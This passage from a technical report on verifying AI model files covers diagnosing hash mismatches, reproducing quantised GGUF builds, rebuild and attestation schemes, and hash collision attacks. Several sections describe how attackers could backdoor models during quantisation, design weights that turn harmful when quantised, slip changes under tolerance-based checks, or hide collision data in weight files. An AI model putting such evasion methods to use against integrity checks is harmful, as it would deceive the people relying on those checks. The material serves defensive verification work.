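A mismatch shows that the file differs from the original, or that the checker and the person who made the reference followed different rules. The checker should first confirm the hash function, the rules of any Merkle tree and the list of excluded files. The failing file should stay where it is, unused, because a new download might overwrite evidence of an attack. These tests can then separate the usual causes:

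| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Download the file again, preferably from another source, and hash it | The new copy matches |
| Wrong version | Look up the file's digest among those of other releases | It equals the reference value of another release |
| Re-saved file | Hash the tensors instead of the files | The tensor digests match |
| Tampering | Compare the file with the reference copy and trace where it came from | The differences have no harmless explanation |

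Corruption often shows in the file's size, because an interrupted download is too short. If the size is right, the checker can hash the same file twice. Two different digests mean the computer is not reading the file reliably, probably because of a faulty disk or memory chip. If two separate downloads both fail to match the reference but have the same digest, random transfer errors are almost certainly not the cause. Either the source has a different file, or both downloads came through a cache with a damaged copy.

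When a file turns out to be another release, the owner may have moved a branch, or an administrator may have typed the wrong version number. It could also be a rollback attack, so the checker should find out who chose that version before accepting an innocent explanation.

The tensor test requires a tensor reference, or a reference copy from which the checker can compute one. Even if the tensor digests match, the checker has to compare the file digests of the chat template, the configuration and any program code. If the tensors differ in every layer, somebody may have fine-tuned the model or converted it to a less precise number format.

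Sometimes the file on disk matches but a digest of the weights in GPU memory does not. If the digest is correct after the operator reloads the model, the likely cause is a memory fault. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs with error correction count the errors they repair, and that any user can read the count. A rising count may come from a failing chip or an attack, so the operator should also find out who else was running programs on that GPU.

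No single test proves tampering. Comparing the file with the reference copy shows which bytes have changed, and if the copy is unavailable, a Merkle tree can at least locate the changed blocks. Disk damage tends to corrupt a whole block of adjacent bytes, often replacing them with zeros. A new line in a chat template that sends users' messages to an unknown address is obviously deliberate. A single altered weight is harder to judge because it could be a random error or a deliberate change.

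Most mismatches are harmless, but an operator who stops at the first plausible explanation can miss an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 1,000 mismatches, 800 come from corruption, 150 from wrong versions, 49 from re-saved files and one from tampering. Before any tests, the chance that a given mismatch is an attack is 1 in 1,000. If a clean download from another source gives the same wrong digest, that rules out corruption and raises the chance to 1 in 200. If the digest also belongs to no known release, the chance rises to 1 in 50. If the tensor digests also fail to match, only tampering remains. An operator who assumed that every mismatch was a bad download and deleted the file would be right 800 times, but would also delete the evidence of the attack.

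## Matching converted and quantised models

Converting a model to a less precise number format changes most of its tensors, so the converted file matches neither the publisher's file digests nor its tensor digests. People who run models on their own computers usually have a converted file, often made by a third party. They may have a correct, signed reference value for the original weights but nothing to compare their own file with.

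The number of people this affects is uncertain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes about 4 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to quantised versions of other models. But according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems inflate them and a company may download a model once and then rely on its own copy. The report's count of derived models leaves out files repackaged for local use, which are especially common for small, popular models.

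*Quantisation* means storing weights with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and usually faster. Publishers mostly release weights at 16 bits each, and llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, can reduce this to between 1.5 and 8 bits. Its common 4-bit formats shrink a 140 GB model to roughly 40 GB. They divide the weights into small blocks and store a whole-number code for each weight and a *scale* for each block. Multiplying a code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. In a simplified example with a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.32, −0.11 and 0.68 are stored as the codes 3, −1 and 7 and recovered as 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7.

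### Why two honest conversions can differ

The bytes of the quantised file depend on the original weights and on other factors, including the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor. A label such as Q4_K_M, llama.cpp's name for a popular 4-bit preset, does not fully specify the recipe, because a converter can override the preset and keep some tensors at higher precision under the same label.

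Some converters also run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to collect statistics on how important each weight is. llama.cpp saves these statistics in a file called an importance matrix, or imatrix, and uses them to prioritise preserving the important weights. A different imatrix can therefore produce different codes.

The compiler and the processor affect the arithmetic. To choose a block's scale, llama.cpp tries several and keeps the one with the smallest error. This involves many calculations of the form *a* × *b* + *c*, which a processor can round once or twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and works out 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Real computers keep far more digits, but when two scales fit a block almost equally well, a difference in the last digit can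 change which one llama.cpp chooses.

Rounding once requires a combined instruction, and a compiler setting called *floating-point contraction* controls whether the program uses it. Arm64 chips, such as Apple's, have the instruction, and a common compiler uses it by default for these chips. Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, and a program compiled for the most basic of these cannot use the instruction.

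Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured the effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They quantised it into four formats on an Apple computer and an x86 computer, using the same release of llama.cpp and no imatrix. Repeated conversions on the same computer produced identical files, but three of the four formats differed between the two computers. Only Q8_0, an 8-bit format that does not search for a scale, matched. All four formats matched when they turned contraction off on both computers.

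Turning it off barely affected quality. The 4-bit model's perplexity on a standard text rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 per cent, an increase too small to distinguish from zero given a standard error of 0.005. This test covered only one model and one format. A llama.cpp contributor had already reported the problem and proposed the setting as the default in July 2026, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

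### What publishers disclose

To find out whether users could rebuild the files they actually run, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face with models in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only its header. They then looked for four things:

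- the full-precision weights
- the name and version of the quantisation program
- the imatrix, if the converter had used one
- the build environment, meaning details such as the compiler, the processor type and the contraction setting

None of the 198 repositories had all four. The weights and any imatrix were available for 148 of them, but this count is generous because it accepts the weights of the model named as the repository's base. For a fine-tuned model, those are the weights before fine-tuning. If the repository itself must supply full-precision weights in GGUF, the number falls to 111.

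GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no header could have passed this part of the test. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting.

The result of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, and Liu and Tsai stress that it does not mean the files are impossible to rebuild. Someone can guess the missing settings, try them and accept the file if the digests match. The build environment may also make no difference to some files. Liu and Tsai did not show that it changes the bytes of 44 files in the sample, which either had formats that do not normally use a scale search or had not been tested.

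### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file from each of four repositories in the sample. All four came from one publisher, who discloses more than most and supplies the full-precision weights, the imatrix and the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many tensors matched the published file exactly.

| File | Tensors in file | x86, published information only | x86, recipe added | arm64, published information only | arm64, recipe added and contraction off |
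|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 140 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 140 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 184 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 298 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 298 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

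The published information alone reproduced only one of the eight files, and that one was not a Q4_K_M file. With the recipe and the contraction setting, seven of the eight matched on x86 and five on arm64. The recipe can be read from each quantised file's header, which lists the format of every tensor, but the model card gave only the preset's name. On x86 the recipe was enough for the newer models, since the default build already had contraction off. Someone willing to guess the environment can therefore rebuild at least three of the 198 files in the sample.

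Two of the arm64 failures were harmless. In one tensor, some blocks contained only zeros, and the two processor types stored different codes for the same zeros. The Qwen2.5-7B failure was real. The file was made with an older llama.cpp release, whose build depended on the processor of the computer that compiled it, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the published bytes. A publisher who did not record the environment may be unable to reconstruct it later.

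These matches cover only the tensors. llama.cpp writes the imatrix file's path into the header, so someone who kept that file in a different folder would get a different file digest. The researchers also took the chat template and other header data from the published file, so the comparison could not have revealed a malicious template.

They also checked two earlier steps, conversion and computing the imatrix. For one model, they converted the developer's original weights to full-precision GGUF and got a file identical to the publisher's. When they recomputed an imatrix from the same model and text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005 per cent, but using the new imatrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised model. A publisher who wants others to rebuild a file therefore has to supply the imatrix itself and record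 its digest.

### Signing, rebuilding or attesting the conversion

The easiest remedy is for whoever converts the model to sign the quantised file, for example in the OMS format. Users can then check who published the file and whether it has changed since. If the model's developer also made the conversion, users who trust the developer need little more. If a stranger made it, the signature doesn't prove that the file came from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who plants a backdoor during conversion can still sign the file validly.

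A recommended way to check a converted model is to rebuild it. Whoever converts the model signs a manifest listing the digest of the full-precision weights, the conversion recipe, the importance matrix (imatrix), the build environment and the chat template. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion, compare digests and record the results in a public log, so ordinary users only have to look up the outcome. A match shows that the conversion followed the manifest. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim if every honest rebuild produces the same bytes.

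Rebuilding a file does not show that its inputs are safe. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantises them, and an honest rebuild will reproduce the harmful file exactly. Liu and Tsai cite published attacks of this kind, although their own preliminary attempt to repeat one on a small model failed. The person converting the model could also choose a harmful imatrix. Rebuilding requires the full-precision weights, so the public cannot check a secret model this way.

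A rebuilder could save work by checking a random sample of the blocks. If *m* out of *N* blocks are altered and the rebuilder checks *k*, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the rebuilder must check roughly 810,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one block is altered, the rebuilder must check 95 per cent of the blocks for the same chance, so sampling saves little work.

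The remaining option is to have protected hardware do the conversion and attest to it. In a protocol from *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware creates a key pair and signs a report that includes its public key and identifies the software it has started. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model so that only that hardware can read it, and sends it. The hardware decrypts and quantises the model, then returns the result encrypted. This suits secret weights, and it could also work for conversions on GPUs, which may not produce the same bytes each time.

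As with any attestation, an outsider has to trust the hardware. The attestation report shows that an approved program ran on certain weights, but not that the program is correct or the weights harmless. The protocol is intended for cases where auditors test the quantised model while the developer deploys the full one. The attestation connects the two files, but the auditors still have to argue that the models behave alike.

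A faithfully converted model can still work badly, so users need to test it even when the digest matches. Liu and Tsai mention a separate test of 327 GGUF files, *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), which found defective files among official releases. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small models, found that 2-bit versions can be unusable without any warning, and measured one with about 2,400 times its normal perplexity. It recommends a quick perplexity test or questions about 100 common words before deployment.

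### Reproducible builds in Debian

Rebuilding from source, which can supply reference values for firmware, is already routine for ordinary software. A build is *reproducible* if repeating it in the same environment always gives the same bytes. The Linux distribution Debian has worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. According to a figure cited by Liu and Tsai, over 96 per cent of the packages in one Debian release came out identical in tests on x86.

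In May 2026 Debian made reproducibility a requirement. Its software now blocks new packages from entering the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates to packages that were reproducible before and no longer are (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). In a follow-up message, Gevers added that maintainers can ask for exceptions and that he hopes the number of exceptions will fall.

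The follow-up also distinguishes two tests. One varies the build environment to find hidden causes of difference. The other, at reproduce.debian.net, uses the recorded environment to try to rebuild the packages Debian distributes. Gevers considers the second test the one that matters to users, though some people call it easy. It depends on `.buildinfo` files, which record the build environment. Debian developers designed these files in 2014, according to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026). By June 2026, every package in a basic container image of Debian's development version was reproducible, according to kpcyrd (2026).

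GGUF has no counterpart to the `.buildinfo` file. Many of the differences that Debian had to remove were in details such as dates, folder names and file order, which a build tool can set to a fixed value without affecting the program. When quantised copies of a model differ, the differences are in the weights, so they can't be removed afterwards. The converter has to either choose a setting that gives the same result everywhere, such as turning contraction off, or record the environment so that others can recreate it. Debian can also enforce its rule because every package goes through its release process, whereas the GGUF files in the sample came from 61 separate publishers.

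### Why "nearly equal" is weaker than a match

When an exact rebuild fails, a checker might compare the weights directly and accept small differences. Differences that arise without tampering are small. In Liu and Tsai's 4-bit model, the contraction setting changed 0.22 per cent of the weights, typically by 1.4 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a weight's code by one step typically moved the weight about 20 times as far, so crude, large-scale tampering stood out.

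However, a tolerance accepts an enormous number of files, where a digest accepts only one, and an attacker can pick the most harmful. Liu and Tsai estimated that someone could change about 2 million of the 1.1 billion 4-bit weights in their model, scattered at random, and stay within the tolerance a checker would need if the build environment were unknown. With carefully chosen changes, they altered the next word the model produced on two of three test prompts while staying below every threshold.

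The size of a change in the weights is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers. Even with identical weights, tiny rounding differences can build up as a model generates text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significantly different responses after a change in the number or version of the GPUs. Setting a tolerance for differences in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that models within it will behave alike.

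Approximate comparison requires the reference copy, or a rebuilt one, instead of just a 32-byte reference value, because two nearly equal files have unrelated digests. Small differences can also accumulate if each new version only has to be close to the previous one, so the tenth may be far from the original.

An approximate comparison is more useful for tracing where a model came from. *Atlas* (2025), a proposed system for recording how people build models, suggests including model fingerprints in these records to follow a model through fine-tuning, after which its digest no longer matches. Similar fingerprints are good evidence that one model descends from another, but they do not rule out deliberate changes along the way.

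### A draft format for lifecycle records

If conversions were recorded in a standard form, a checker would at least know what to rebuild. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes signed records for a model's training data, weights, quantisation and deployment, and for each answer it gives. Each record contains the digest of an earlier one, so a checker can work backwards from an answer to the training data. The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft that the IETF has not endorsed. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October, but Liu and Tsai cite a second version from 26 August.

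The quantisation record in the March version identifies the source weights, output file, method and quantisation program, each by name, digest or both. For each layer, it also gives the digests before and after conversion and the size of the rounding error. The draft advises checkers to reject a model if these errors are too large, since unusually large errors may indicate tampering.

This error check is another approximate comparison, because quantisation always introduces errors and the limit has to allow for them. A weight halfway between two codes can be rounded to either with almost the same error, which leaves an attacker many choices that look normal. The check also cannot detect source weights that an attacker has designed to turn harmful when quantised, because an honest conversion of them would have ordinary errors. Sharif lists this threat and cites a success rate of 88.7 per cent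 for it.

Liu and Tsai object mainly that the format does not require the calibration data or a description of the build environment. The digest of the quantisation program shows whether two people have the same program, but someone with a different processor cannot use the digest to build an equivalent program. Another recent proposal, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), records software versions and the type of accelerator used in training, though partly as digests, which can only confirm a guess. To make a rebuild possible, the record should give the compiler, the processor type and the settings in plain text, with digests for the weights and the imatrix.

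## Hash collisions: probability, attacks and effects on a store

In practice a digest matches only one file, but in theory every digest matches an enormous number of files, and two of these could end up in the same reference store. The odds of this happening by accident depend on the length of the digest and the number of files. Whether someone can cause it deliberately depends on how well the hash function has withstood cryptanalysis.

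### Accidental collisions

Suppose a store holds *n* different files, each with a *b*-bit digest, and the digests behave like random numbers. The first file can have any digest. The second avoids that digest with probability 1 − 1/2^*b*, the third avoids both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/2^*b*, and the last avoids all the others with probability 1 − (*n* − 1)/2^*b*. The product of these probabilities is the chance of no collision at all. For small *x*, 1 − *x* almost equals e^(−*x*), so the product is close to e^(−*S*/2^*b*), where *S* = 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1). This sum equals the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is nearly *n*²/2 for a large store. The chance of at least one collision is therefore

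*p* ≈ 1 − exp(−*n*²/2^(*b*+1))

Mathematicians call this the birthday formula, after the puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday (23). It gives very different answers for long and short digests:

| Items in the store | Digest length | *n*²/2^(*b*+1) | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion chunks | 256 bits | 4.3 × 10^−54 | about 4 × 10^−54 |
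| 100,000 files | 32 bits | 1.16 | about 69 per cent |
| 1 million files | 40 bits | 0.45 | about 37 per cent |

In a store of a trillion 64 KB chunks, an accidental collision between 256-bit hashes is not worth planning for, because disk errors are far more likely. Such a store would hold about 65 petabytes, roughly twice what the Hugging Face Hub held in 2024. Disk makers typically promise no more than one unreadable sector for every 10^15 bits read, so reading the whole store once could turn up about 500 of them.

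Short digests collide with fewer files than people tend to expect. To keep the risk of a collision below one in a million, an owner can store about 93 files with 32-bit digests, 1,480 with 40-bit digests and 6 million with 64-bit digests.

These figures are for a collision anywhere in the store. A false match is less likely when a checker compares one file with one reference value, because an unrelated file matches a 32-bit digest once in 4.3 billion cases. Looking the file up in a catalogue of 100,000 others raises the chance of a false match to about 1 in 43,000. A short digest can therefore be a reasonable label for a few dozen models on somebody's disk but a poor key for a public catalogue.

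### The short hashes of Stable Diffusion models

Stable Diffusion is a family of image-generating models, and its users share many modified versions. A popular program for running them, stable-diffusion-webui, shows a short hash of each model so people can say which one they used.

To compute its original hash, the program skipped the first 1,048,576 bytes of the file, took the SHA-256 digest of the next 65,536, and kept the first eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. In a 4 GB model, the hash covered about one byte in 61,000. The birthday formula underestimates the risk of a collision here because it assumes that different files have unrelated digests. Two models always have the same hash if their hashed bytes are identical, and those bytes can be identical whenever fine-tuning leaves the layer stored there unchanged. Anyone could also replace the rest of the model without changing the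 hash, so they would not need to search for a collision.

The function also gave odd results for short or missing files. If a file was shorter than the skipped part, the function hashed nothing, so every such file had the same value. If a file was missing, it returned "NOFILE", so a script that only compared two results would have reported a match between two missing files.

The newer version hashes the whole file with SHA-256 and displays the first ten characters, or 40 bits. (A comment in the program wrongly labels this a SHA-1 hash.) Hashing the whole file fixes the worst problem, but 40 bits are still too few to stop a forger. Finding an altered file with the right ten characters takes about 1.1 trillion trials, or 18 minutes at a billion trials a second. The attacker can hash the beginning of the file once and vary only the end for each trial.

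The program already computes the full digest, so users lose nothing by recording all 64 characters. According to Civitai's *Model versions*, the image-model sharing site accepts up to 100 SHA-256 digests per bulk search request and rejects any that are not exactly 64 characters long. It silently omits unknown digests from its response, so a script that matches results to files by their position in the list could put the wrong name on a file, even with full-length digests.

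A reference hash must be designed to resist attackers as well as be long enough to make accidental collisions unlikely. The tool for hashing GGUF files in llama.cpp uses a fast 64-bit hash called xxHash by default. For a million tensors, the chance of an accidental collision is only about 1 in 37 million, but xxHash is not designed to resist attackers. The tool also offers SHA-256, which is the right choice for a reference value.

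### What an attacker has to control

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of deliberate collision. In an *identical-prefix* collision, the attacker chooses the same opening bytes for both files, then computes a short stretch that differs between them. In a *chosen-prefix* collision, the two files have completely different beginnings, and the attacker computes a stretch to add to each. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 process a file in order and carry forward only an intermediate value. Once this value is the same for both files, the attacker can add any common ending and the digests will still match.

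A second preimage is much harder to find because the attacker has to match a file that somebody else wrote.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | MD5 | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-prefix collision | Both files, with one shared beginning | Seconds on a PC | About $11,000 in 2020 | Infeasible |
| Chosen-prefix collision | Both files, with any two beginnings | About a day on a PC | About $45,000 in 2020 | Infeasible |
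| Second preimage | Only the replacement file | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |

A collision therefore threatens a reference mainly when the attacker wrote the original file. For example, a dishonest vendor could get a harmless file approved and later deliver a harmful one with the same digest. An intruder who arrives after an honest developer has recorded a digest cannot do this, because the developer's file was not prepared for a collision.

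An owner who has nothing better can therefore still use an old MD5 value to recognise a firmware image, provided nobody hostile helped to make the image. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the best preimage attack on the full MD5 function in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, but such attacks remain theoretical.

An attacker can meet this condition without writing the whole file, but must insert the computed stretch and know everything that comes before it. An employee who can edit a finished model just before the developer hashes it can do this, and so can a stranger who converts the model for other people. Someone who only contributes training data cannot, because nobody can predict the exact weights that training will produce.

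### From MD5 to SHA-1

Researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. In December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues used a chosen-prefix collision and about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to obtain a certificate authority certificate that web browsers would have accepted as genuine. The real authority had signed a harmless certificate with the same MD5 digest. The attack worked even though the researchers controlled only part of the signed file and had to predict the serial number and time that the authority would put in it.

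Flame, espionage software discovered in 2012 mainly in the Middle East, used the same kind of attack in practice. A Microsoft licensing service was still issuing certificates signed with MD5. Flame's makers obtained one and transferred its signature to a colliding certificate that could sign programs. Flame could then pose as a Windows update on a local network. Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-malware*, reconstructed the attack from the forged certificate and estimated that it took at least about 2^46 MD5 computations. A government could easily run that many, and so could many companies.

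SHA-1 lasted longer. Wang, Yin and Yu announced a theoretical attack in 2005, and Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published the first real collision in February 2017 in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, naming the attack SHAttered. It took about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor and 110 years on a single GPU. The attack produced two PDF files with different visible contents and the same SHA-1 digest. It was an identical-prefix collision, which limited its uses.

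Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin (2020) removed that limit in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They computed a chosen-prefix collision in two months on 900 consumer GPUs and used it to create two encryption keys with different owners' names, so that a signature certifying one was also valid for the other. They paid about $75,000 and estimated that a better-prepared attacker could do it for $45,000.

SHA-1 still matters to people who download models because Git traditionally uses it to identify commits. A pinned commit on the Hub is therefore a weaker reference than the SHA-256 digest of the weights. Since 2017, Git has had a version of SHA-1 that detects signs of the known attacks and rejects the files. The pointer files are also awkward to forge, because their format allows only one way to write each of them and leaves no room for the data an attacker must compute to create a collision. Images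 and program files in the repository can hold such data, which is another reason to record file digests as well as the commit.

### Would weight files suit a collision attack?

Many bits in a weights file barely affect the model's answers, so the file might seem a convenient place for the computed stretch. The stretch is also small. In SHAttered it was 128 bytes, the size of 64 two-byte weights, and a file may contain billions of weights.

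However, the attack determines nearly all the bits in that stretch, including those that set each weight's sign and size. If the stretch fell in an ordinary layer, some of the 64 weights would probably be huge and could ruin the model's output. The low-order bits of the weights are therefore less useful to an attacker than they appear. A hostile supplier would instead look for bytes that the program ignores or hardly uses, which large binary formats tend to have.

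The attacker also needs the two files to behave differently. In an identical-prefix collision they differ in only a few dozen bytes. That was enough for the PDFs because a PDF viewer can follow instructions that select one picture or another. Program code and firmware can branch too, but weights contain no such instructions. Altering a few weights can easily damage a model, but using them to plant a precise hidden behaviour would be much harder. A chosen-prefix collision avoids this difficulty because the attacker can start with two different models.

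A reviewer who found 128 bytes of random-looking data in a configuration file would ask what they were for, but in a weight file the same bytes would be hard to spot because weights also look random. This is a good reason to refuse MD5 and SHA-1 for any model whose supplier is under inspection. With SHA-256, the supplier would first have to find a collision, and nobody knows how to do that.

### How close attacks on SHA-256 have come

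SHA-256 mixes each 512-bit block into its running value in 64 steps, sometimes called rounds. Cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking weakened versions with fewer steps. They look for two inputs whose differences cancel out by the last step. The attacker can control the differences in some steps by choosing the inputs, but in the rest the differences have to follow the needed pattern by chance. The probability of that usually falls steeply as the number of steps grows.

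This work progressed little for more than a decade. A 2013 attack reached 31 steps in theory, but nobody carried it out at the time. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reported an actual colliding pair of inputs at the cryptography conference ASIACRYPT in 2024. Finding it took 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads.

Several results then appeared in quick succession. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gained six steps by automating the search for promising patterns of differences, which had previously been done by hand. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions on 35 steps practical. It reused patterns from an easier problem in which the attacker may also choose SHA-256's starting value. That value is fixed in the real function,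 so solutions to the easier problem are not pairs of colliding files, but they were a useful guide. A June preprint from some of the same researchers, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), holds the current record of 38 steps.

| Steps attacked, out of 64 | Estimated work | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Low enough to carry out | Practical | Li and colleagues, CRYPTO paper |
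| 36 | 2^58.1 | Within practical reach | Li and colleagues, June preprint |
| 38 | 2^104.3 | Theoretical | Li and colleagues, June preprint |
| 39 | – | The method gives no effective attack | Li and colleagues, June preprint |
| 64 (full SHA-256) | 2^128 by brute force | No known shortcut | – |

Attacking 36 steps takes roughly a thirtieth of the computations SHAttered needed. Attacking 38 steps takes about 80 trillion times as much work as attacking 36. A machine computing a billion billion digests per second would need nearly 800,000 years for the 38-step attack, and the full function has 26 more steps.

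The record could jump rather than keep rising by a step or two a year. In early 2005 the best published attack on SHA-1 covered 53 of its 80 steps, and within weeks Wang, Yin and Yu announced one on the full function. A similar jump seems unlikely for SHA-256, because it spreads each input block over its steps in a more complicated way and two decades of attempts to repeat that success have failed. Twelve years passed between the theoretical attack on SHA-1 and the first real collision. If SHA-256 followed the same course, owners would have time to move their references to another function, as long as they acted on the first warning.

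Preimage attacks cover more steps because they only have to be faster than a brute-force search of 2^256 trials. Guo and colleagues extended the record from 45 steps to 47. This work is also theoretical and does not help anyone forge a file.

SHA-512, which NVIDIA uses in some of its firmware manifests, has 80 steps and a wider security margin. The June preprint describes an attack on 39 of those steps with a complexity of 2^178.

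### BLAKE3

Xet identifies chunks with BLAKE3, a newer function with seven rounds. Each round does far more mixing than a SHA-256 step, so the number of rounds broken is not directly comparable with the number of steps. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2023), who helped design BLAKE3 and was arguing for its adoption, reports in *Reasons to prefer blake3 over sha256* that feasible attacks break two of the seven rounds, or 29 per cent. He also put feasible attacks on SHA-256 at 31 steps, a year before anyone had carried out an attack on that many. The practical record has since passed 31 steps.

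BLAKE3 is faster than its predecessor, BLAKE2, partly because its designers reduced the number of rounds. IETF's *The BLAKE3 Hashing Framework* (2024), an expired draft, states that BLAKE3 was meant to be just as secure. Researchers have published an attack that takes 2^180 steps on the scrambling function inside BLAKE3 with all seven rounds. The attack does not produce a collision, and it takes far more work than a brute-force collision search, which needs 2^128 trials.

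The main reason for caution about BLAKE3 is that fewer people have tried to break it. According to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash*, a team choosing a hash function for the Ethereum cryptocurrency found BLAKE3 the fastest candidate but preferred Keccak-256, a close relative of SHA3-256, because cryptographers had studied it for much longer. A storage service that hashes petabytes has good reason to choose the faster function, but for a 32-byte value that has to last for decades, the longer history of study behind SHA-256 or SHA-3 is worth a few extra seconds of computing.

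### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would weaken hash functions much less than it would weaken today's common digital signatures. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, could find a preimage of a 256-bit digest in about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. That is still infeasible, especially since the steps must run in sequence and splitting the search across machines helps less than it does with ordinary computers.

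*Quantum Algorithm for the Collision Problem* (Brassard, Høyer and Tapp, 1997) describes a method for finding collisions that takes about 2^85 steps for a 256-bit digest. It also needs a table of about 2^85 entries that the quantum computer can read in superposition, meaning many entries at once, and nobody knows how to build one anywhere near that large. A later algorithm by Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher (2017) does not need memory that can be read in superposition, but takes about 2^102 steps. A reference that relies on SHA-256 should therefore remain secure against quantum computers, though the signature on it may not.

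Developers who want a larger margin can use SHA-384 or SHA-512, as the NSA requires for US national security systems. Wilcox-O'Hearn takes the exclusion of SHA-256 from new government designs as a sign that the agency lacks confidence in it. But SHA-384 and SHA-512 have the same basic design as SHA-256, so the rule seems more likely to reflect a preference for longer digests.

### Two files at one address

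A store that deduplicates by digest discards the second of two colliding files. Anyone who later requests the second file receives the first, and the usual check shows a match because the digests are equal. If an attacker uploads the harmful file of a colliding pair and a reputable user later uploads the harmless one, the store will give everyone the harmful file.

WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari, provided a public example in 2017. Its developers kept the source code in Subversion, a version-control program that used SHA-1 to avoid storing the same content twice. On 23 February, hours after the SHAttered announcement, one of them added the two colliding PDFs to the repository. WebKit's *Add a test verifying cache deduplication is not sensitive to SHA1 collision* records that the files were for testing whether the browser's own cache could handle such a pair.

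Øyvind (2017) reproduced the problem for Subversion's developers with a new, empty repository. Subversion accepted both SHAttered PDFs, but when he asked for a fresh copy, the first file arrived and the second failed with a checksum mismatch. The expected and actual values in the error message are 32 hexadecimal characters long, the length of an MD5 digest. Subversion had evidently used SHA-1 to decide that the files were the same and MD5 to check what it read back. MD5 is the weaker function, but it exposed the error because the two files collide only under SHA-1. By then, Subversion had already saved the wrong data.

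The damage at WebKit went beyond one unreadable file. SecurityWeek's *Apache Subversion System Affected by SHA-1 Collision* reports that the corrupted repository accepted no further commits. Deleting the two colliding PDFs did not repair it, and a mirror could no longer synchronise beyond the revision that contained them. One participant in the discussion proposed replacing the repository with a mirror that stopped just before that revision. The damage was accidental, but any user with permission to add files could have done the same to another Subversion repository with two PDFs from a public website. Subversion's developers released a tool that rejected the PDFs and later fixed Subversion itself.

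In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *SHA-1 collision broke SVN*, Gutmann (2017) called this bad programming rather than a cryptographic attack, because a program should not destroy its own repository when an identifier is not unique. He was right that a better program would have refused the second file. But the program's designers had no practical reason to test that case until cryptographers produced the PDFs, and developers of stores that rely on SHA-256 are in the same position today. They can test how a store handles a collision without finding a real one by temporarily truncating the hash to its first 16 bits.

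### The compare-by-hash dispute

WebKit's trouble was relevant to an older argument about *compare-by-hash*, the practice of treating two pieces of data as identical if their digests match, without comparing the bytes. Designers of systems such as Venti had defended it by pointing out that a collision was far less likely than a disk error.

Henson (2003) rejected this comparison in *An Analysis of Compare-by-Hash*. A storage system can often detect a disk error and try again, but two colliding blocks collide every time, and the system does not detect it. The usual probabilities also assume random input, and real data is not random. Her most practical objection was that people break hash functions within years, while stored data and the programs that manage it can last for decades.

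Black (2006) replied in *Compare-by-Hash* that the practice was completely reasonable. The chance of an accidental collision is too small to matter, whatever the consequences would be. Where someone may try to cause a collision, the designer should choose a hash function for which nobody can find one.

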